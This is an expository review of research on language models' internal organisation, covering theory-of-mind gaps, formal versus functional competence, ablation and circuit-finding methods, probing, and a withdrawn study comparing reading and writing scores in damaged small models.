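If a reminder restores an ability that a model failed to use, the model can't have lacked it entirely. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested this with short stories about people. Llama-3.1-8B identified a character's mental state 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted what the character would do only 28.9 per cent of the time. Both tests offered two options, so answer format can't explain the difference. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so something biased the model towards the wrong option.

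Adding a reminder of the mental state to the prompt raised the model's score for predicting behaviour to 63.2 per cent without changing its weights. A little training on related questions brought the score to 69.7 per cent. Much of the gap therefore came from the model not using information it could already extract. Both tests measure comprehension, so large dissociations can also occur within comprehension.

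### Continuing a sentence and interpreting a pronoun

Lam and colleagues looked in models for a human asymmetry between choosing whom to mention next and interpreting a pronoun. After "John praised Bill", people tend to mention Bill next, because "praised" suggests that Bill did something to deserve it. But if the next sentence starts with "He", they take it to mean John more often than they mention John in their own continuations.

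This asymmetry doesn't require separate components. Suppose people mention John next 20 per cent of the time and Bill 80 per cent, and use "he" for 90 per cent of mentions of John but 45 per cent of mentions of Bill, since pronouns usually refer to the subject of the previous sentence. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that "he" means John is (0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45), or one third. The same expectations therefore give John a probability of 20 per cent in production and 33 per cent in interpretation.

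Lam and colleagues tested four models with four kinds of prompt, using 271 verbs. Six of the 16 combinations showed an asymmetry between interpretation and production in the same direction as people's. The closest match was Llama-3.3-70B with yes-or-no questions. Its bias toward the subject was 21 percentage points higher in interpretation than in production for verbs like "infuriated" and 31 points higher for verbs like "praised". In people, the differences were 17 and 35 points. But the verb affected the model's answers much less than it affected people's.

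Prompting the model to continue the sentence, the task the human participants had done, gave the least human-like results overall. The yes-or-no version matched people most closely, but its "production" task was to judge whether the next sentence would begin with the subject. Both tasks in that version therefore tested comprehension, and the match is weak evidence of how the model generates text.

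## Comparing the circuits behind grammar tasks and meaning tasks

Some researchers disable parts of a model or trace the parts that a task depends on, because scores from undamaged models can't show which parts those are. Most of these researchers have looked for a division between grammar and reasoning, because neuroscientists have found one in the human brain. Researchers could use the same methods to look for a division between generation and comprehension.

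### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is the ability to get the form of language right. It lets English speakers tell that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" couldn't, and use "are" after "the dogs in my bedroom" even though the nearest noun, "bedroom", is singular. Functional competence covers the other abilities people need to do things with language, such as reasoning, knowing facts and working out what someone else thinks.

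A model's formal and functional competence can differ. Mahowald and colleagues cite evidence that models handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but have trouble inferring from it that better syntax means better semantics. They count word meanings and how these combine in a sentence as formal, and general knowledge about the world as functional, so the distinction doesn't exactly match the one between grammar and meaning.

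The distinction comes from research on the brain. Mahowald and colleagues report that a network of brain regions responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or read computer code. People with global aphasia, who can barely speak or understand language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported a stricter test in July 2026. Hope Kean, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues gave wordless puzzles to two people whose strokes had severely impaired both their understanding and production of language. In one puzzle, the participants saw two lists of numbers, worked out the rule that turned one into the other, and applied it to new lists. In another, they completed a grid of geometric patterns. Both participants did as well as a control group, and they could use gestures or a sketch to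 explain the rules they had found.

This is only a single dissociation, but the two patients are unlikely to have solved the puzzles just because they were easy, since the puzzles got steadily harder and the patients still did about as well as healthy people. Their cases are strong evidence against the theory that people need language to find abstract rules, though both had used language all their lives before their strokes.

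The researchers also scanned healthy adults. Neither inferring rules nor judging syllogisms engaged the language regions. Inferring rules engaged the multiple demand network, a set of regions active in many difficult tasks, but judging syllogisms apparently did not.

None of this evidence separates generation from comprehension. The two patients had lost much of both, and the language network is active in both.

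### What an ablation can prove

If disabling part of a model makes the model fail a task, that part was necessary for the task but may do nothing specific to it. For example, removing a car's battery silences the radio, even though the battery only supplies power.

To show that a part is sufficient for a task, an experimenter has to disable everything else and find that the task can still be done. Neurologists can't do this to patients. The case of the woman who finished other people's phrases is the closest to such an experiment, if Geschwind's explanation of it is right.

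Even a claim of necessity depends on how the experimenter disables the part. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, compare three methods:

- Zeroing. If a neuron's value is always between 9 and 11, zero is an extreme signal, and later layers never met anything like it in training.
- Averaging. This is milder, but the average can also be abnormal. If a neuron is at 0 for singular nouns and 10 for plural ones, its average of 5 may never occur.
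- Swapping. The experimenter inserts the value that the neuron has on a similar input with a different answer, such as "the key" in place of "the keys". Each value is then one that the model does produce.

Swapping has a drawback of its own, which is that it supplies evidence for the wrong answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compares the three methods on one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers disabled the neurons most important to one task and measured how many percentage points the model lost on other tasks of the same kind:

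| Neurons disabled | Swapping | Averaging | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Swapping therefore did most of its damage by misleading the model rather than by depriving it of the neurons. All three methods hurt performance on tasks of the same kind more than on other tasks, so the choice of method changes the size of the effect more than its direction.

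Compensation can cause the opposite error, making a necessary part look unimportant. Hanna and colleagues cite earlier work on self-repair, in which components that had seemed irrelevant to a task take over when an experimenter disables the ones that normally perform it. This happens without retraining, because the model's later layers receive a different input and respond differently.

Self-repair casts doubt on subtractivity, the assumption that damage adds nothing to a system. The damaged model has no new weights, but some of its components perform functions they didn't perform before.

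### Units that prefer sentences to nonsense

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the test that neuroscientists use with brain scanners to find the brain's language regions. They gave models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and looked for units that responded more strongly to the sentences. A unit is one of the numbers in the residual stream after a given layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers in the stream after each, which makes 131,072 units.

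Disabling the 1 per cent of units with the strongest preference for sentences severely impaired the models. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B with those units disabled continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With a random 1 per cent disabled, it continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Across ten models, disabling even the 0.125 per cent of units with the strongest preference caused a large fall in scores on language tests, while disabling random units made little difference.

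Hanna and colleagues doubt that these units are a language network. Some neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing those values less precisely can ruin a model. They argue that a search for large differences in activity tends to find such outliers, and that zeroing them severely damages the model, whatever their function.

The claim about the search is weaker than it looks, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-value, which divides the difference between two conditions by a measure of the spread within them. If a unit's values are all 20 times larger, the difference and the spread both grow 20-fold and the t-value stays the same. But outliers could still rank highly for other reasons, and the random control would probably not detect this, since a random 1 per cent of units has only a 1 per cent chance of including any given outlier.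 A better control would zero units with equally large values but no preference for sentences.

Selectivity is a more serious problem. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the human dissociation between language and thought "is not evident in LLMs", because a model without its language units can't process the question in any task. The MIT researchers could give their patients puzzles without words, but these models accept only text. We would expect performance to collapse on every task whether the model had lost a language network or something else that the whole model needs.

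AlKhamissi and colleagues used similar tests to look for units specialised for demanding reasoning and for thinking about other minds. They found convincing units for demanding reasoning in only three of ten models, and for thinking about other minds in only four.

### How to find a circuit

Hanna and colleagues wanted evidence that parts of a model are sufficient for a task as well as necessary, so they looked for circuits. A circuit is a small subgraph that keeps most of the model's performance on a task when the rest of the model is ablated. They studied five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo) on five formal and five functional tasks. The last column gives each circuit's average size as a share of the model's connections.

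| Task | Example and expected continuation | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| *Formal* | | |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → are | 0.71% |
| Pronoun gender | "Maria said that" → she | 0.40% |
| "Never" or "ever" | "The customer that the managers liked has" → never | 2.24% |
| Category names | "Roses are a type of" → flower | 4.75% |
| Made-up plurals | "There was one trult. Now there are two" → trults | 2.08% |
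| *Functional* | | |
| Recipients | Alice and Bob are at a store, and Alice gives water to → Bob | 3.24% |
| Contents of boxes | A list of what is in each box, then "Box F contains the" → apple | 4.54% |
| Object colours | A list of coloured objects, then a question about one → orange | 3.00% |
| Later years | "from the year 1842 to the year 18" → 43 or above | 1.05% |
| Capitals | "France, whose capital," → Paris | 0.99% |

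They also ran the last task in reverse, from capital to country. For each task and model, they found the circuit in four steps:

1. Write 500 pairs of inputs that need different answers, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". One is the clean input and the other the corrupted one.
2. Choose a task score, m. For verb agreement, m is the total probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the total probability of verbs that don't.
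3. Estimate how much each connection matters. The connections, or edges, run from each attention head or feed-forward layer to the later ones.
4. Add edges in order of importance until the circuit recovers at least 85 per cent of the model's performance.

Testing edges one at a time would take far too many runs, so the third step uses a shortcut called edge attribution patching. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimated effect is:

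(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥm

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the clean input and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one. The gradient ∇ᵥm measures how fast the task score changes as the input to v changes. If u's output were a single number that rose by 2, and each unit of increase lowered the score by 0.3, the estimated effect would be −0.6. This estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, which is often wrong, so Hanna and colleagues measured the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. They ranked edges by the absolute size of the effect, because a circuit should also include edges that work against the right answer.

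The fourth step needs a measure of how much performance the circuit recovers. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean input but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted input. If the score is then m_C, the circuit's faithfulness is:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the intact model's score and m_∅ is its score on the corrupted input. In their illustration, which uses the made-up plurals, the intact model scores 3.51, the corrupted run −2.41 and the circuit 3.29. The faithfulness is therefore (3.29 + 2.41)/(3.51 + 2.41), or 0.96.

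The circuits that Hanna and colleagues describe as sufficient for their tasks are sufficient only in a limited sense. When a circuit is tested, the rest of the model still runs, on a sentence almost identical to the clean one. Both "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet" need a verb next, so the parts of the model that work this out can stay outside the circuit without lowering its faithfulness. The circuit accounts for the choice between "are" and "is", but it may leave out most of what the model needs to process an English sentence.

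### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

If models had something like the human language network, circuits for formal tasks should resemble one another and differ from circuits for functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured resemblance in two ways. Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness is the faithfulness of one task's circuit when the model does a different task. The medians were:

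| | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which task supplies the circuit |

Measured by overlap, formal circuits are only slightly more similar to one another than to functional ones. Two circuits of 100 edges each share about 26 edges at an overlap of 0.15 and about 20 at an overlap of 0.11.

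These overlaps are low but far from negligible. Simulated random circuits mostly overlapped with the real ones by less than 0.02. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country are nearly the same task, but their circuits overlapped by only 0.43. When Hanna and colleagues reworded the task about later years to be about prices or number sequences, the overlaps in Llama 3 ranged from 0.25 to 0.31.

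Differences in circuit size also limit overlap. On average, the pronoun circuit contains 0.40 per cent of a model's edges and the category circuit 4.75 per cent. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only about 0.08. Sizes vary more among the formal tasks than among the functional ones, which may partly explain why formal circuits don't overlap more.

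Some of the overlap is not specific to any task. Every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward layers, and most of the edges shared by every circuit ran from one feed-forward layer to another. But removing these shared edges lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Hanna and colleagues also rewrote the functional tasks without sentences, for example as "1842 < 18", and got similar results in Llama 3, so the overlap between formal and functional tasks did not arise just because both were in English.

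Cross-task faithfulness separates the two kinds of task more clearly. Circuits recovered more performance on tasks of their own kind, and when tasks were clustered by which circuits worked for them, the five formal tasks grouped together. The separation was clearer still when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or individual neurons instead of edges, but these circuits were much larger, typically 20% to 40% of the model.

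The absolute figures are small, however. With a cross-task faithfulness of 0.11, a circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another, so a circuit for verb agreement is not a general grammar system.

### Why the two measures disagree

Overlap treats all edges alike, whereas cross-task faithfulness depends mainly on the important ones. Suppose that a task has a circuit of 100 edges, that ten of them account for 70 per cent of the performance, and that the effects of edges simply add up. Compare two other circuits of 100 edges:

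- Circuit Y contains only the ten important edges from the original circuit. The overlap is 10/190, or 0.05, but Y recovers 70 per cent of the performance.
- Circuit Z contains 40 of the 90 minor edges. The overlap is 40/160, or 0.25, but Z recovers only about 13 per cent.

In a real model, the effects of individual edges aren't simply additive. Edges form chains from input to output, so a circuit can contain nearly all of another task's edges and still fail at that task because one edge in a chain is missing.

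Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure because it takes importance into account. But larger circuits tend to do better on other tasks, and a circuit can score well partly because it leaves out edges that work against the right answer.

They conclude that models have a loose collection of mechanisms for formal tasks, and that any of several combinations may be enough for the same task. This would explain why circuits that share few edges can partly perform each other's tasks. It is also evidence against modules in the strict sense, because a part isn't necessary if another combination can replace it.

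The results for the functional tasks are less secure. A circuit is informative only if the model can do the task, and the models got the recipient task right only 55 to 79 per cent of the time. OLMo scored 42 per cent on the box-contents task. The category task is also hard to classify. It is formal under Mahowald and colleagues' scheme, but some researchers treat knowing that a rose is a flower as knowledge about the world. Its circuit also grouped with the functional ones when circuits were compared by overlap.

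### Probing for form and meaning

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect information in a model's activations without disabling any part of the model. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* uses probes to compare form and meaning in base and chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen. A form item pairs "Mice are hurting a waiter" with "Mice was hurting a waiter". A meaning item pairs "A whisk adds air to a mixture" with "A cup adds air to a mixture". The researchers trained a probe at each layer to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable sentences using only the last token's vector.

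A classifier can succeed by exploiting quirks of the dataset, so they also trained one on random vectors and corrected for its score, r:

corrected score = raw score × 2(1 − r)

A raw score of 0.90 stays at 0.90 if the random vectors score at chance (0.5), but falls to 0.72 if they score 0.6.

The models did better on form than on meaning whether the researchers used probes, sentence probabilities or direct questions. Form also became detectable in earlier layers. These results fit a division between form and meaning, but the greater difficulty of the meaning items explains them equally well. One agreement rule covers thousands of sentences, whereas the meaning items require separate facts about objects such as whisks and helmets.

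The researchers also found that scores for meaning rose with scores for form across English, Chinese and German, and suggest that models' grasp of meaning depends on form. This is weak evidence, because it covers only three languages and a model that has seen more text in a language will probably be better at both. Probing also can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

### Ablations in larger models

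The ablations in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* suggest a much cleaner division than Hanna and colleagues found. The researchers studied six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the 0.1 per cent of feed-forward neurons with the largest estimated effect in favour of the right answer. These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Swapping the values of one task's neurons lowered the models' scores by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 points on tasks outside it. Testing on tasks that weren't used to select the neurons makes it less likely that the drop was due to chance.

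Part of the disagreement may come from how many neurons the researchers counted. When they took the top 0.05 per cent, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them. When they took the top 5 per cent, the ratio fell to 1.4, about the same as in Hanna and colleagues' circuits (0.15 to 0.11). The most important neurons may be specialised, while the many less important ones are shared.

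The choice of tasks matters too. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports shared units for tasks as closely related as these. Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks were more varied, so low overlap among them is compatible with a shared mechanism for agreement. Similar wording can't fully explain the results, though, because grouping the tasks by prompt similarity recovered the four domains much less accurately than grouping them by shared neurons.

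The claim that this organisation mirrors the brain's now needs some revision. The researchers put syllogisms in the same domain as arithmetic because they expected both to use the multiple demand network in people. The MIT scans, by some of the same researchers, suggest that this network isn't involved in judging syllogisms. If so, a model that uses the same neurons for syllogisms and arithmetic differs from the brain in this respect.

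Even zeroing the language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores in other domains by only 0.7 points. This also appears to conflict with the results of AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models could do nothing after losing their language units. The likely explanation is that AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled units that distinguish sentences from nonsense, while in the newer experiment the disabled neurons distinguish, for example, "that boy" from "those boys". A model can lose these neurons and still process a question about whether a rubber duck floats.

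### Reading and writing in the same prediction

All the circuits and ablation scores come from tasks in which the model completes a text. To continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", a model has to process the subject and produce the verb, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Hanna and colleagues' circuits run from input to output, so each includes both. The newer study measures the importance of neurons only at the last position before the answer, so it leaves out what they do at earlier words. Its only example of longer text is an answer about a rubber band, which the researchers inspected after zeroing 5 per cent of the neurons.

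These experiments therefore compare kinds of content, not generation with comprehension. Mahowald and colleagues define formal competence as what people need both to produce and to comprehend a language, so even if formal and functional circuits were completely separate, generation and comprehension could still share all of their components or none.

The same method could address that question if an experimenter kept the content fixed and changed the task. The experimenter could find one circuit for completing "France, whose capital," and another for judging whether Rome is the capital of France. Because the second task still requires predicting "yes" or "no", the experimenter would also need circuits for yes-or-no questions on unrelated subjects, to separate the parts that judge the statement from the parts that handle the answer format.

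## Ablating small models while scoring reading and writing

Few researchers have damaged a model and then scored generation and comprehension on the same material. Saldaña Ulloa made the most direct attempt in July 2026, but withdrew the test because it could never have detected a model that writes what it can't comprehend. Any experiment that takes both scores from the same probabilities will have the same problem.

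The models were small base models, namely GPT-2, Meta's OPT and EleutherAI's Pythia, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Each test item had a context, a correct form and a competitor. With the context "The keys on the cabinet", for example, the correct form could be "are" and the competitor "is". There were two scores:

- Ranking, the measure of comprehension. The model passes if it gives the correct form a higher probability than the competitor.
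- Writing, the measure of generation. The model passes if greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, writes the correct form.

Saldaña Ulloa then disabled a single attention head, all the attention heads in a layer, or a feed-forward layer, one at a time, and measured how far each score fell. If disabling one part had hurt only ranking and disabling another had hurt only writing, the result would have been a double dissociation.

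### Twelve models that seemed to couple the two abilities

A first version of the paper, dated 29 July, compared the two scores in undamaged models. It counted the items that a model ranked correctly but didn't write, or wrote but didn't rank correctly, and compared this count with the number expected if the two scores were unrelated.

Pythia-410M, for example, ranked 76 per cent of the items correctly and wrote 50 per cent correctly. If the two scores were unrelated, we would expect mismatches on 0.76 × 0.50 + 0.24 × 0.50, or 50 per cent of items, but there were mismatches on only 26 per cent. All 12 models that could write any of the forms had fewer mismatches than expected. If each model had been equally likely to have more or fewer than expected, the chance of all 12 differing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 0.0005.

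The first version presented this as evidence that models couple reading and writing, whereas people can lose either one alone, as in alexia and agraphia. A revision dated 31 July gives three reasons why the test can't support conclusions about dissociation.

### Why a written form always wins the ranking

Suppose both forms are single tokens. Let p(v) be the probability the model gives to token v after the context, t the correct form, and k the competitor.

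1. Greedy decoding writes t only if p(t) ≥ p(v) for every token v in the vocabulary.
2. The competitor k is in the vocabulary, so p(t) ≥ p(k).
3. Therefore t wins the ranking, unless the two are exactly tied.

On this test, a model cannot write a form but fail to recognise it, just as a runner cannot win a race without beating every rival. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds for a trained model, a damaged one, or one with random weights.

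This rules out, before the experiment starts, the half of the double dissociation that matters for GPT-4's story about the house, in which a model writes the right answer but fails to rank it above the wrong one. The other half, ranking correctly without writing correctly, is possible but unsurprising, because it is much easier to score the right answer above one competitor than above the whole vocabulary. Pythia-14M ranked 76 per cent of the items correctly and wrote none of them correctly.

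The proof also explains the results from the undamaged models. If a model ranks a share c of the items correctly and writes a share w, and every item it writes is also one it ranks correctly, then the share of mismatches must be c − w. The reported figures fit this:

| | Ranked correctly (c) | Written correctly (w) | c − w | Reported mismatches | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80% | 43% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
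| OPT-125M | 78% | 43% | 35% | 35% | 54% |
| Pythia-160M | 78% | 27% | 51% | 51% | 63% |
| Pythia-410M | 76% | 50% | 26% | 26% | 50% |

The other eight models also fit, to within a rounding error of one percentage point. The number of mismatches expected from unrelated scores is c + w − 2cw, which exceeds c − w by 2w(1 − c). This difference is positive for any model that writes at least one form and ranks at least one wrongly. All 12 models were therefore bound to look coupled, so the probability of 0.0005 is not evidence that they are.

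The same problem undermines a more surprising claim in the first version. T5 models have a separate encoder and decoder. In three of them, the encoder and decoder represented the same text very differently, with separations of 0.74, 0.87 and 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no similarity. None of the three wrote a form that it ranked wrongly, and Saldaña Ulloa concluded that reading and writing stay linked in behaviour even when they are physically separate in the model. But T5's written answers were also single tokens, so the test could hardly have shown anything else.

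No model wrote a form that it didn't recognise, but this result was certain whether or not generation and comprehension have separate components. By Davies's argument about probabilities, it therefore doesn't change the odds between the two theories.

The proof does not cover longer forms, because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time while a ranking can compare whole phrases. Suppose the two tokens of the correct phrase have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and each is the most probable token at its position. The two tokens of a competing phrase have probabilities 0.4 and 0.9. Greedy decoding produces the correct phrase, but the competitor ranks higher because its total probability is 0.36, compared with 0.20 for the correct phrase.

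This model writes a phrase that it fails to "recognise", but only because greedy decoding picks each token without considering later ones, so the mismatch is not evidence about comprehension. Longer forms therefore make the missing result possible, but it is uninformative unless the experimenter also changes how the model chooses or how the ranking works.

### Damage without a common scale

Pass-or-fail scores are crude, so an experimenter might prefer to measure how much each lesion lowers the underlying probabilities. To call a lesion selective, the experimenter then has to show that it hurt one ability more than the other, which requires measuring both kinds of damage on the same scale.

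The usual solution is to divide each fall by the standard deviation of such falls across all lesions. This works badly when the falls have heavy tails, with a few lesions doing far more damage than the rest. Suppose 99 lesions lower both scores by 0.1, and one lowers ranking by 5 and writing by 20. The standard deviations are then about 0.49 for ranking and 1.98 for writing. Each of the 99 lesions seems to lower ranking by 0.21 standard deviations and writing by only 0.05, so it looks selective even though it lowered both scores equally.

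Saldaña Ulloa found heavy tails of this kind. The indices meant to measure selective damage correlated with total damage at −0.88 to −0.97, so 77 to 94 per cent of their variation reflected the lesion's overall severity.

A correlation this strong can arise without any selective damage. If every lesion lowers the writing score three times as much as the ranking score, a mild lesion might lower ranking by 0.1 and writing by 0.3, and a severe one might lower them by 2 and 6. The difference between the two effects is then 0.2 for the mild lesion and 4 for the severe one, and it correlates perfectly with total damage. This makes the severe lesion look much more selective than the mild one, when writing is just more sensitive to damage.

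In the paper's separate experiments on copying, disabling single parts had uneven effects. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model repeat what followed it. Disabling the strongest induction head changed the score on a copying task by 1.41 in Pythia-70M but by only 0.06 in GPT-2. Even the Pythia-70M change was less than one standard deviation above the average for 24 randomly chosen heads, so some of the random heads must have had large effects too.

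Replacing each drop in score with its rank removes the heavy tails, because the worst of 100 lesions is ranked hundredth however much worse it is than the next. But the rank version had almost no power to detect a dissociation, because chance alone produced values as high as 0.96. This is probably because most single parts do very little, so their order on either score is mostly noise.

This difficulty follows from Glymour's argument about partial damage, since nobody knew in advance how much each ability depended on each part. Shallice's test compares two lesions on each task separately, so it needs no common scale and seems to avoid the difficulty. But even lesions that passed the test would be hard to interpret here, because of how the two scores are built.

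### Both scores contain the same number

Let a be the logarithm of the target's probability, b the competitor's, and c that of the most probable token. The graded ranking score is a − b, and the graded writing score is a − c. Suppose that the model gives the target a probability of about 30 per cent, the competitor 5 per cent and the top token 50 per cent, and that a lesion then lowers a by 1:

| | Before | After |
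|---|---|---|
| Target (a) | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Competitor (b) | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Top token (c) | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Ranking score (a − b) | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Writing score (a − c) | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Both scores fall by exactly 1. In a real model, the other probabilities would rise a little to keep the total at one. But if the lesion affects only the target, the logarithms of the others all rise by the same amount, so the two scores still fall together. This happens because both formulas include the one number that changed, but it could be mistaken for evidence that ranking and writing depend on the same component.

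Saldaña Ulloa found that this shared term explained 96 and 57 per cent of the variance in the two scores. That is enough to produce a correlation of about √(0.96 × 0.57), or 0.74, even if the competitor and the top token changed independently. Once the shared term was removed, the correlation was only 0.13.

That small remainder doesn't show that the abilities are separate either. Without a, the ranking score depends only on the competitor and the writing score only on the top token. After "The keys on the cabinet", one lesion might make "is" more probable, which would lower only the ranking score. Another might make "were" more probable when it is already the top token, which would lower only the writing score. These lesions would pass Shallice's test, but they affect different words and need not involve any difference between comprehending and generating.

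### Ablations, but no lesion study

The revised paper describes disabling heads and layers, but its discussion still states that no lesion study was done. That sentence is most likely left over from the first version, where it was accurate. In that version, Saldaña Ulloa disabled induction heads and feed-forward layers to study copying, and tested whether an induction head was needed to distinguish real words from impossible letter strings, but none of these ablations compared ranking with writing.

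The first version's wording also allows another reading, because it defines the missing lesion study as an intervention that "selectively removes comprehension while sparing production, or vice versa". On that reading, even disabling every part of a model would not count as a lesion study unless a valid score showed that some of the damage was selective.

Saldaña Ulloa calls the stronger claim, that models have no separable component for reading or writing, a conjecture. Under either interpretation, the withdrawn test supports neither that conjecture nor its opposite.

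### Comparing the input and output matrices

The paper also looks in the weights for a division between reading and writing. It treats the input embedding, at the start of the model, as a "reading code" and the output matrix, at the end, as a "writing code". This comparison uses no behavioural scores, so neither the nesting proof nor the shared term affects it.

The comparison uses four measures of similarity. The first compares the overall geometry of the two matrices. The second and third are computed once one matrix has been rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. The second measures the remaining mismatch, and the third measures how closely each token's two vectors point in the same direction. The fourth counts how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours in one matrix are also among its ten nearest in the other. Saldaña Ulloa rescales each measure so that unrelated random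 matrices score 0 and identical ones score 1, then averages the four into an index.

GPT-2 and OPT score 1 automatically, because they use one matrix for both jobs. The informative cases are the Pythia models, which learn two:

| Pythia model | Index | Share of neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.226 | 0.159 |
| 70M | 0.349 | 0.396 |
| 160M | 0.308 | 0.451 |
| 410M | 0.327 | 0.534 |
| 1B | 0.348 | 0.585 |
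| 1.4B | 0.335 | 0.588 |

The two matrices are clearly related but far from identical. Randomly reassigning the tokens reduces the share of common neighbours to zero, so the matrices' general shape doesn't explain the resemblance. The index shows no reliable trend with size, even though one of the parts it averages, the share of common neighbours, rises at every step.

The relationship also changes during training. In Pythia-160M, the measure of overall geometry rose from 0.015 at the start to 0.494 after 4,000 steps, then fell to 0.210 by the end. The output matrix moved about 3.2 times as far from its starting point as the input matrix. This ratio was between 3.2 and 3.4 for both rare and common tokens, so the difference does not come mainly from common tokens, even though the output matrix gets a learning signal for every token at every step.

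Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, had already found that the output matrix changes more than the input matrix. They fitted one matrix to the other with a linear transformation, then compared each token's input and output vectors. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.574 in OLMo-1B and 0.518 in Pythia-2.8B. They also compared a version of OLMo-1B that uses one matrix for both input and output with a version that uses two. The shared matrix was more similar to the separate output matrix (0.719) than to the separate input matrix (0.525).

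Lopardo and colleagues attribute this bias to the output matrix getting a stronger learning signal early in training, because it is directly connected to the training objective. When one matrix handles both input and output, next-token prediction mostly determines its values, and the model's first layers receive vectors that suit them less well. Lopardo and colleagues reduced the bias by strengthening the signal from the input side during training, which supports their explanation.

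The matrices are still not good counterparts of human reading and writing systems, because the layers between them interpret words in context and determine what the model writes next. Saldaña Ulloa describes the comparison as an analogy.

Damaging the matrices wouldn't imitate the human disorders either. A person with pure alexia can't read but can still write a letter. A model without its input embedding couldn't process a prompt for a story or a question about one, and a model without its output matrix couldn't write the story or the answer.

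Whether a model has one matrix or two is also mostly an engineering decision. Lopardo and colleagues report that the Qwen3 models use one matrix up to 4 billion parameters and two from 8 billion up. Sharing a matrix saves a lot of memory in a small model, where these matrices make up much of the total, but can reduce performance in a larger one. This difference seems a poor reason to conclude that the small Qwen3 models have a single system for reading and writing and the large ones have two.

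Saldaña Ulloa also tested whether models with more similar matrices have more closely coupled behaviour, and found a correlation of 0.00 across 12 models. Given the nesting, however, the measure of coupled behaviour depends only on how many items a model ranks correctly and how many it writes correctly. For Pythia-410M, these two accuracies alone give a coupling of 0.56, the reported figure. The correlation therefore isn't evidence that the matrices don't matter, since it only compares their similarity with a function of the two accuracies.

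### Designs that the proof doesn't cover

The negative result applies when both scores come from the probabilities after one context, but not when an experimenter asks the model about a passage in a new prompt. GPT-4 wrote the house story using one series of next-token distributions and answered the question about the sketches using another. No inequality links the two series, so a model can write a story well and fail every question about it. The proof therefore neither strengthens nor weakens the results of West and colleagues.

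It also doesn't apply to scores for long texts. Whether a story of several hundred words makes sense depends on how its parts fit together, and a single comparison of two tokens can't measure that. The revised paper lists generating several tokens and using models with separate pathways as designs still to try.

Unlike the withdrawn test, these designs don't keep the content and format nearly identical for both abilities. Small base models such as GPT-2 and Pythia are bad at answering questions even when undamaged, so a lesion has little room to lower their scores. Instruction-tuned models are better subjects, but Saldaña Ulloa's study included none.

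Nobody seems to have published a reply to the withdrawn test, but other experiments on damaged models have used longer texts. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) scores the text that such models generate, but treats the results as a "controlled stress test of model behavior" rather than as evidence of what each part of the model normally does.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) scores models on both long answers and separate short questions. The researchers disabled attention heads in 11 models until a model's retelling of Cinderella, or its instructions for making a sandwich, broke down in a chosen way. They then gave the damaged models 15 short-answer items on comprehension and repetition in new prompts. The median number of correct answers fell from 8.5 before the damage to 4 after it.

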